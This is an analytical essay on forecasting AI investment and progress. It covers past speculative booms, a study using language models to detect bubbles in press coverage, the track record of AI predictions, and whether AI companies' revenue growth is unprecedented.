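
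AI plausibly has all four of Goldfarb and Kirsch's factors, so speculation in AI shares is unsurprising. But the factors are little help in predicting when the speculation will end, or whether companies will then cut their investment.

### Britain's railways in the 1840s

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850. Construction came later because of how the companies raised money. An investor paid a small deposit for a new share and promised the rest in instalments, which the company could demand as the work proceeded. Parliament passed 272 railway acts in 1846, when share prices were already below their peak, and the companies then called in the instalments to pay for construction.

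Investment therefore kept rising for about two years after share prices had turned. According to The Indian Express' *Could the AI bubble burst?*, it peaked at 6.7% of national income. It began to fall in 1848. The record spending of 1847 resulted from decisions that promoters and investors had made in 1845, so it was not a reliable sign of health. The instalments also made the crash worse, because many shareholders had to sell other shares to pay them.

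Companies never built about a third of the railway lines that Parliament had authorised. Even so, the network grew from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000 between 1843 and 1850, and the number of passengers more than doubled. According to the Indian Express, about 90% of the infrastructure built during the boom remained in the British rail system. Although the technology worked, shareholders lost money, partly because rival companies had built lines to compete for the same traffic.

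### American telecoms, 1996–2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local telephone markets to competition, and new companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. The industry's annual capital spending roughly doubled by 2000, to more than $100 billion, and then fell by about half in three years. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. WorldCom followed in July with $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. That month Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that by some estimates the industry had close to $1 trillion of debt and had cut about 500,000 jobs.

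Internet traffic grew through both the boom and the bust. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies technology bubbles, estimated that the main American networks carried roughly 3,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and about 28,000 at the end of 2000. He estimated that traffic then nearly quadrupled during two years of bankruptcies, reaching about 110,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2002.

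The companies failed because they had built for traffic that doubled every three months, the mistaken belief mentioned in the previous section. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every three months grows 4,096-fold, compared with 8-fold if it doubles every year. Engineers were also learning to send far more data down each fibre, so the same traffic needed fewer fibres. Odlyzko told Tech Brew (2025) that bubbles come from poor estimates of a venture's prospects, and that people generally err on the optimistic side.

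The telecoms bust shows that AI investment could fall even while use grows rapidly, if that growth is slower than builders assumed when they signed their contracts. A forecaster should compare those assumptions with actual use, as telecoms investors could have done at the time with Odlyzko's estimates.

The Indian Express notes that the surplus cable left after the crash made internet services cheaper and helped companies such as Amazon grow into major platforms. However, more than half of the listed dot-com companies had failed by 2004.

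### Electricity

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) lists electric power among the technologies people compare to AI. Electrification took decades and included more than one speculative episode. In 1882 British investors rushed into electric-lighting companies, most of which soon failed. In America, electric motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1900 and about 80% by the end of the 1920s. By then, holding companies had piled debt on top of the local utilities. Utility shares fell by almost 90% between 1929 and 1932, and Samuel Insull's Chicago utility empire collapsed.

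Utilities cut construction drastically, but the Great Depression would have forced them to anyway, so electricity is a weak test of whether a boom causes its own fall in investment. Electricity generation was back above its 1929 level by the mid-1930s.

### Crash, investment fall and technical failure

In most of these cases, the shares crashed and investment fell, but the technology succeeded. For comparison, the table also includes shale oil and cloud computing, which appeared in the previous section, and the enthusiasm around 2000 for hydrogen fuel cell cars.

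| Boom | Did shares crash? | Did investment fall? | Did the technology fail? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British railways, 1840s | Yes, by about two-thirds | Yes, from 1848 | No |
| US electric utilities, 1920s | Yes, by almost 90% | Yes, in the Depression | No |
| US telecoms, 1996–2002 | Yes, with many bankruptcies | Yes, from 2001 | No |
| Fuel-cell cars, around 2000 | Yes, leading makers lost over 90% | There was little large-scale building to cut | Mostly: very few people drive one |
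| US shale oil, 2010s | Yes, from 2014 | Yes, in 2015 and 2016 | No, output later set records |
| Cloud data centres, 2010s | No | No lasting fall | No |

People remember most of these booms because they ended badly, so the share of crashes in this table isn't a reliable base rate. This is the selection error described in the previous section. The table is more useful for showing the link between share prices and investment. Shares crashed in four of the five infrastructure booms, and investment fell in all four. In the fifth, shares didn't crash and investment held up.

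This suggests forecasting a crash in share prices and a fall in investment separately. Suppose a forecaster gives AI shares a 50% chance of a crash, and thinks that investment would fall in 80% of the cases with a crash and 15% of those without. The probability of an investment fall is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 15% = 47.5%. The 80% is lower than the table's four out of four because some crashes with no investment fall have probably been forgotten. Railway investment kept rising for two years after the shares peaked, so a crash near the end of the forecast period might not affect spending until after the period ends.

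### "Crying Wolf"

Investors could also look for warnings in the press. *Crying Wolf* (2026), a working paper by Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis, examines the record of such warnings. It uses large language models to analyze nearly 796,000 articles that *The Economist* published between 1843 and 2013, and compares them with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries. The five most informative signs were strong speculative stories, warnings from regulators, excessive risk-taking, worries about valuations, and reports of euphoria, according to Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026).

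On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a severe market collapse within six months. Such collapses followed 5.7% of the time, so the press overstated the danger by a factor of about 3.5. Yet one of the researchers' models, using the same kind of articles, gave a 97% probability that there was an AI bubble in September 2026. Two alternative models put the probability at about 40%.

The press can exaggerate and still be informative. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain before days when it rains 20% of the time, and a 90% chance before days when it rains half the time. She is badly calibrated, but people who know her record can correct for it. The researchers did something similar by asking whether warnings had become more frequent than usual. What matters is whether journalists "are warning louder than usual", as Grotteria put it in a statement quoted in *Academics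 Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026).

The 5.7% is the frequency of a collapse in the next six months, whereas the 97% is the probability that a bubble exists now. If a bubble is equally likely to burst at any point in the next three years, the chance that it bursts within six months is one in six. A 97% probability of a bubble then implies a 16% chance of a collapse from a bubble bursting in the next six months, and a 40% probability implies 7%. Kurir's *Svetu preti finansijski krah* rightly points out that the 97% is not the probability of a crash. Grotteria and Othen (2026) were less careful in the business school's own article about the research. They titled it *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, although the researchers accept that recognising a bubble doesn't reveal when it will burst.

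How far to trust the 97% is another matter. Kurir reports that the model gave 89% for 1889, just before the crisis at Barings bank, 92% for 2000 and 97% for 2007. These are impressive hits, but a model that often went above 90% in ordinary times would have scored them too. Portfolio gives a broader test. When the researchers compared a random month from a bubble with an ordinary month, their preferred index was higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the dot-com bubble, the figure was 94%. (Wilkins presents the 94% as the probability of a bubble at that time, which seems to be a misreading.)

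An index that ranks months correctly 74% of the time can justify a probability of 97% only when its reading is extremely high. A rough calculation can assume that one month in ten belongs to a bubble, and that the index follows a bell curve in both bubble and ordinary months, with the same spread but a higher average in bubbles. The 74% then implies that the two averages are about 0.9 standard deviations apart. A reading 2.4 standard deviations above the average for ordinary months has a Bayes factor of 6, which raises the probability of a bubble from 10% to 40%. Reaching 97% takes a Bayes factor of about 290, which requires a reading 6.7 standard deviations above that average. The researchers' models may well use more information than this, but the calculation makes the 40% easier to believe than the 97%.

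Another reason to prefer the lower figure is that the language models' training data included information about the great crashes, as the researchers acknowledge. This may have influenced the scores the models gave to, for example, an 1845 article about railway shares. The training data couldn't include what happened after the 2026 articles, so the index may work less well on the present than its record suggests.

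Even at 40%, the current reading is well above the historical average. The researchers found that after the index rose, Nasdaq returns tended to be considerably weaker over the next one to two years, even after they adjusted for inflation, interest rates and valuations.

### How long booms ran after the warnings

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, warned Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, on 3 December 1996 that share prices were irrationally high. Greenspan gave his speech about "irrational exuberance" two days later. The broad American market then rose for another 45 months and more than doubled. Investors who sold on Shiller's warning missed this rise, and even at the low of March 2003 prices were above where they had sold.

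Other warnings came much closer to the peak. Acadian's *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* collects headlines from *The New York Times*. One from 30 April 1929, about four months before the market peaked, reported a warning to businessmen that "speculative mania" endangered the nation. Another from 2 March 2000, eight days before the Nasdaq peaked, described internet shares in Asia as looking and feeling like a bubble. The headlines also disprove the popular argument that a bubble can't exist while everyone is talking about one, since people argued about speculation throughout 1929.

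Warnings don't reliably become more frequent as the peak approaches, either. Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, describes a 2025 study by Stolborg and Greenwood of individual companies whose shares soared. The proportion of articles that treated Yahoo as a bubble was about twice as high in 1997 and 1998 as when its shares collapsed. Many journalists had apparently given up after being wrong for so long. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, fewer than 10% of the articles in the study used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued". These findings fit poorly with the idea behind *Crying Wolf* that a surge in warnings marks a bubble. One possible reason is that *The Economist* writes mainly about whole markets and economies, while most coverage of a single company follows that company's news.

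According to Rebalance360, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu made an early prominent comparison between AI and the dot-com era in October 2024. The investor Ray Dalio followed in January 2025, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of the beginnings of a bubble in August 2025. AI shares began to fall in October 2026. If that was the peak, it came about 24, 21 and 14 months after the three warnings. All three gaps are longer than those of 1929 and shorter than Shiller's. Altman's remark would have been wrong as a prediction for the next twelve months but might have been right as a prediction for the next two years.

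## How past predictions about AI turned out

The founders of AI research deserved the field's reputation for promising too much, but forecasters in 2021 and 2022 badly underestimated how well AI models would soon do on tests. In 2025 a group of well-informed forecasters predicted test scores fairly accurately, but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Anyone correcting a new forecast for past errors therefore needs to know who made those errors and what kind of question they concerned.

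### Early promises and AI winters

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He also famously predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers usually date that prediction to a 1965 book, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960.

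Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that much of it was real. For example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be improving their own design and transforming science by 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine 16 years later than that, in about 1994, give or take ten years.

But people often exaggerate early predictions when they retell them. Simon expected humans to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he wasn't predicting the end of human jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter accused him of making up quotations and describing demonstrations that never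 took place.

The optimists weren't typical of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer.

Funders lost patience anyway. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI research in all but two universities. DARPA, the American military research agency, cut its AI spending at about the same time. Many histories call this the first AI winter, although Muehlhauser notes that they disagree about how severe it was. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson considered 1975 to 1985 a boom.

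The second winter followed the success of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the market for specialised AI computers had already collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations could do the same work more cheaply. DARPA cut its AI budget again, and Japan's ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

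The late 1980s are a closer precedent for today's investment boom than the first AI winter, which was mainly a cut in public research money after researchers failed to deliver. In the second winter, the slump came even though companies had working products and paying customers. Muehlhauser thinks the promises of the 1980s mostly concerned useful, narrow programs, so the mistake was about the size of a market rather than the arrival of human-level AI. Researchers had seen the danger and coined the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, about three years before the slump.

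Companies also predicted self-driving cars too early. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous vehicle for commercial ride-hailing by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the next year. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla's first taxi service, which began in Austin in 2025, was small and had an employee in each car. Waymo, Google's sister company, showed that the technology could work when it opened a service with no human driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The forecasters had mainly underestimated how long it would take to turn a car that drives well on most trips into one that a company can run safely and profitably in many cities.

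### Why famous failures mislead

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) took a more systematic approach, assembling 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Most often, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away. People have cited this finding ever since as evidence that AI is always twenty years away.

A careful forecaster could keep predicting a later date for AI, so a receding date doesn't by itself show that forecasters know nothing. If AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, it would have a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If it hadn't arrived a year later, the chance for the next 20 years would still be 50%. The forecaster would be at fault only for never lowering the 3.4% estimate. At that rate, the chance of AI not arriving for 60 years is only one in eight, so a long wait is evidence that the estimate was too high.

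Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but they now agree that this finding rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a column recording how people arrived at their dates as one recording whether they were experts. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

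Armstrong found that predictions differed considerably depending on who made them. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so some of the difference probably predates their expertise. Each group also contains few predictions.

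The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a version of it came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Sceptics are harder to find because the collection only includes dated forecasts, and many sceptics never gave a date. For example, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was rightly cautious in 1961 when he said that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed.

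Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions that can be proven wrong are those that set the date too early. By 1992, the 27% in the 1972 survey who had expected it within 20 years were wrong, but nobody could yet tell whether the 42% who expected it after 2022 were too cautious. Any list of failed predictions compiled before it arrives will therefore contain only over-optimistic ones, however cautious most forecasters were.

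Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem, because the answer can turn out higher or lower than the forecast. Publishing every forecast in advance also helps. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 of its year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is far better than a few famous quotations would suggest. However, the grades are self-assigned, and without a probability for each prediction, a reader can't tell a good forecaster from one who chose easy questions.

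### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI models would reach on four tests over the next four years. Two of the tests were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. The other two involved recognising actions in videos and recognising images altered to fool the model. Forecasters on the website Hypermind competed for prizes of $5,000 per test.

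| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH forecast was the worst miss. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect 50% until 2025. They had some reason for caution, because "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had said that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Google then beat the forecast with Minerva, a language model trained on a large quantity of scientific text that wrote out its reasoning step by step. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

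Google announced Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best was still about 7%, so if the announcement had come a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Progress on tests often comes in jumps, so one year's result on one test is very weak evidence about whether forecasters are biased.

The next year, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). Steinhardt's own updated forecasts and those of users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, were reasonably close. Hypermind's forecasters had adjusted too little and were again far too low on MMLU.

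Forecasters in a larger tournament were also too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on other questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved.

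| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts forecast all four outcomes better than the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would make these results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. But all four depended on progress in language models. If they count as only one piece of evidence, that ratio falls to about 3, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts on AI.

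Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So general caution about technology doesn't explain why the participants underestimated AI.

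Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Participants' short-run accuracy was also almost unrelated to whether they thought AI or other threats might wipe out humanity, so we can't tell from these results whose long-term fears are more reasonable.

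The institute has since set up a panel of experts and repeatedly asks them for forecasts about AI. Most of these forecasts are for dates still to come, but in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) the institute judges from recent test results that the median expert still expects much too little of AI.

Forecasters have not always underestimated short-term AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that users had expected faster progress than occurred. The large underestimates came soon afterwards, as language models improved.

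### Mixed records

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the best long-range records. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right, with a few exceptions. He expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a surge of AI-generated propaganda that did not occur.

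*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with several co-authors in April 2025, was more ambitious. It describes AI systems taking over more and more of AI research, with progress becoming extremely fast by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the co-authors, says they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so it's fair to check it against events, although nobody expected every detail to come true.

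*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, puts progress on the quantities it had predicted at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The project later raised this to "more like 75%". The scenario had 32 months to run from its publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same developments would take 49 months and end in May 2029, and at 75% they would take 43 months and end in November 2028. These dates assume that the ratio stays the same, which is doubtful because the scenario depends on progress speeding up once AI does much of the research, and a small delay in reaching that point could put off everything that follows.

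The scores behind the average also varied widely. The lowest, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, attributed this mostly to a changed view of how large the speed-up had been to begin with. The scenario was written before METR published its finding that experienced programmers took about 19% longer on certain tasks when they used AI tools. The AI Futures Project accepts that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. The companies' revenue, by contrast, was higher than the scenario predicted.

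For much of 2023 and 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was 2026 or 2027. By July 2026 it had moved to 2028, even though AI models had in the meantime passed many tests that once seemed difficult. The question's definition explains much of this. A single system has to meet four conditions, which include passing a particular version of the Turing test and learning the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. AI companies have little commercial reason to attempt either. Because the date depends on the slowest condition, rapid progress on the other three may not bring it any closer.

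### Are forecasters too optimistic about real-world effects?

These records suggest that forecasters may underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects on the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly says that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

A survey of 421 people at the end of 2024 provides the best test because it covered both scores and effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025. The ratio in the table is actual progress divided by predicted progress, so a ratio above 1 means that forecasters underestimated progress. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score while the survey was open, the starting value includes that increase.

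| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
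| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The first half of the hypothesis gets only weak support. Forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. The overestimate may partly reflect a faulty test. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 and found that at least 59% of those 138 had flaws that made the test reject correct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole test, so a score of 88% would be very hard to reach by honest means.

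The evidence for the second half is weaker. Forecasters overestimated public concern and greatly underestimated revenue. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports Patel's view, with revenue as a possible exception. But public concern was the only real-world effect that forecasters clearly overestimated, and it is a poor measure of how useful AI is. Revenue is a better measure, and it grew faster than almost anyone expected.

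Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Other records don't fit the hypothesis any better. *AI 2027* overestimated most of the quantities it predicted and underestimated revenue, which is nearly the reverse of the expected pattern. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey of AI experts and judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts predicted at writing text and code, but slower at games and robotics. Games are as easy to score as any test, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI on tasks with a clear score.

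A narrower hypothesis fits these cases better. Forecasters seem to overestimate effects that depend on physical machines, public opinion or the behaviour of people who aren't customers, as with robotaxis, public concern and propaganda. Recently, they have underestimated what AI can do on a computer and what businesses will pay for it. This hypothesis was formed after the outcomes were known and rests on fewer than a dozen cases, so forecasters should test it on new questions before relying on it.

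### Turning a record into a correction

The ratio in the table can be used to adjust new forecasts. For a quantity that moves from a starting value, the ratio is

r = (actual − start) / (forecast − start),

and the corrected version of a new forecast is

start + r × (new forecast − start).

Suppose the current score on a test is 40% and a forecaster expects 60% in a year. If the ratio of actual to predicted gains on similar questions is 1.2, the corrected forecast is 40 + 1.2 × 20 = 64%.

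For quantities that grow by multiples, such as revenue, the ratio should use logarithms, because a $10 billion error is much larger relative to $5 billion than to $100 billion. The ratio then becomes log(actual/start) / log(forecast/start). For the revenue question it is 1.52, using the survey's starting figure. If the respondents had predicted the same 3.4-fold growth from the correct starting figure, it would have been 1.27. Applying that ratio to a current forecast that revenue will double in a year would raise the forecast to growth of 2¹·²⁷, or about 2.4-fold.

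One question is very little evidence for such a large correction. A simple safeguard is to multiply the logarithm of the ratio by n/(n + k), where n is the number of past questions and k is the number it would take to outweigh the forecaster's initial belief that no correction is needed. With n = 1 and k = 4, the revenue ratio shrinks from 1.27 to 1.05, and the corrected forecast is 2.07-fold growth.

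The five tests in the survey have an average ratio of 1.08 (a geometric mean, which treats doubling and halving as equal errors). But the ratios vary so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, so the data don't justify correcting these forecasters' predictions of test scores. The ratios also depend on the starting value. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from 55%, the score before o3, which gives a ratio of 0.78 instead of 0.56.

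Ratios also depend on how far ahead people are forecasting. For MATH, the 2021 forecasts give a ratio of 7.5 after one year and 4.4 after two. For 2025 the ratio could not have exceeded 2.1, because the forecast was 52% and no model can score more than 100%. The ratio fell because of this limit on scores, not because the forecasts were more accurate for later years.

Corrections go out of date as well, because forecasters learn from their mistakes. The people who answered the 2025 survey knew what had happened on MATH, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were hardly inclined to underestimate AI. Applying the first-year MATH ratio to their FrontierMath forecast would have given an impossible score of 144%. Yet a year later, forecasters were again too cautious on at least one measure. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, writes in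 Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January forecast of AI's time horizon on software tasks looked clearly too low.

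## Testing whether a fact about AI is unprecedented

In the survey for 2025, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue more than any test score. Revenue growth is also one of the facts that people most often call unprecedented. Whether it is depends on what they measure, which units they use, and which companies they compare it with. Several other facts about AI are also unprecedented on one scale but ordinary on another.

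### A test in four steps

1. **Name the variable.** "AI companies are growing like nothing before" could refer to users, run rates, booked revenue or market value. The forecaster should pick one, for a stated company or industry and a stated period.
2. **Choose the scale.** Dollar amounts rise with inflation and the size of the economy, so they favour the newest case. A share of GDP removes both effects. A growth rate allows comparison across sizes, but it flatters small companies, which can easily grow tenfold.
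3. **Find the range in past cases.** The forecaster needs the highest and lowest values among cases chosen beforehand, measured in the same way as the new one.
4. **Sort the fact.** It lies within the range, sets a record on a known scale, or has no comparable measure.

When a fact falls within the range of past cases, a forecaster can look at how cases with similar values ended. A record on a known scale requires some extrapolation, but less when the margin is small. A value 10% above the old record, for example, is almost precedented. For a fact with no comparable measure, the forecaster has to reason about its effects directly, because no past case shows them.

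### How surprising a record is

If n cases, including the newest, are independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the newest is a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records over the whole series is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is only 3.6 for 20 cases. A new record late in a long series of this kind is therefore surprising.

Records are more common in a growing series. If a quantity grows by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it reaches a new high in about 53% of years in the long run. With independent draws, the fiftieth year would be a record only 2% of the time. Many booms in a growing economy are "the biggest investment in history, in dollars", so we learn little about any one of them from that description.

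How far a new record exceeds the old one can be informative even when the fact that a record was set isn't. Company sizes typically have a heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x^(−α). A new record is then at least k times the old one with probability k^(−α). If α is 1, which is roughly right for company sizes, half of all new records are at least double the old one and a tenth are at least ten times as large. Doubling the old record therefore doesn't require a new explanation, though exceeding it tenfold might.

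Searching through many measures also produces records by chance. If ten independent measures each cover ten cases, the chance that the newest case ranks highest on at least one measure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Someone compiling a list of what is new about AI can look through dozens of measures and report only the records, so the forecaster should ask how many measures the compiler checked.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

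In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* tested whether OpenAI's projected growth was unprecedented. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and projected that it would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, reaching about $100 billion.

The study found seven American companies that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion within roughly a decade during the past fifty years, excluding those that grew mainly through mergers. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median growth was 1.3 times a year, compared with almost 2 times in OpenAI's plan. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five years. OpenAI was therefore projecting growth of a kind that had happened before, but at a record pace.

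The thresholds leave out some of the relevant history. Nearly all of Nvidia's climb came in two years, when its revenue more than doubled each year from a base of about $28 billion. Revenue at the biotechnology company Gilead rose from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 because of a new hepatitis C drug. So each year of OpenAI's plan had a close precedent, but three such years in a row did not.

The seven companies show how long the climb takes when a company completes it, but not how often that happens. Several hundred American companies have revenue above $10 billion, so the base rate is a few percent at most. The list may also be incomplete, because Epoch AI had no comprehensive database of company revenue. It relied largely on asking three AI models for examples and checking some of the answers by hand.

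### Run rates and booked revenue

Before comparing AI companies with these seven, a forecaster has to make sure that the figures measure the same thing. AI companies usually publicise run rates, whereas the historical figures are revenue that companies booked over a full year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of G a year, the run rate exceeds the past year's revenue by a factor of

G × ln G / (G − 1).

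The factor is 1.14 for a company growing 1.3 times a year, which hardly matters, but it is 1.65 for a company that triples and 2.56 for one that grows tenfold. The comparison is therefore most misleading for the fastest-growing companies, which are the ones people want to test.

Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share offering lets us avoid the problem. The table combines booked revenue figures from the prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The last column shows the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

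| Twelve months to | Booked revenue | Latest quarter × 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | $4.6bn | $8.2bn |
| March 2026 | $9.0bn | $18.9bn |
| June 2026 | $19.7bn | $46.2bn |
| September 2026 | $35.3bn | $67.8bn |

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate in May was $47 billion. That is close to its annualized second-quarter revenue, but 2.4 times its revenue for the twelve months to June. Comparing the run rate with Google's annual revenue would therefore have overstated Anthropic's relative size by that factor.

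### What the companies have reported since

Anthropic's growth is a record even on booked revenue. It booked about $9 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, at the bottom of the $9–13 billion range in which Epoch AI's comparison companies started. Six months later, its revenue over the previous twelve months was 3.9 times as high. No company that Epoch AI found with revenue above $10 billion had grown more than about 2.3-fold in a full year. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue now grew by only 10% a quarter, its annual revenue would pass $100 billion by March 2028, two years after it was $9 billion. If quarterly revenue stopped growing, annual revenue would level off at $68 billion.

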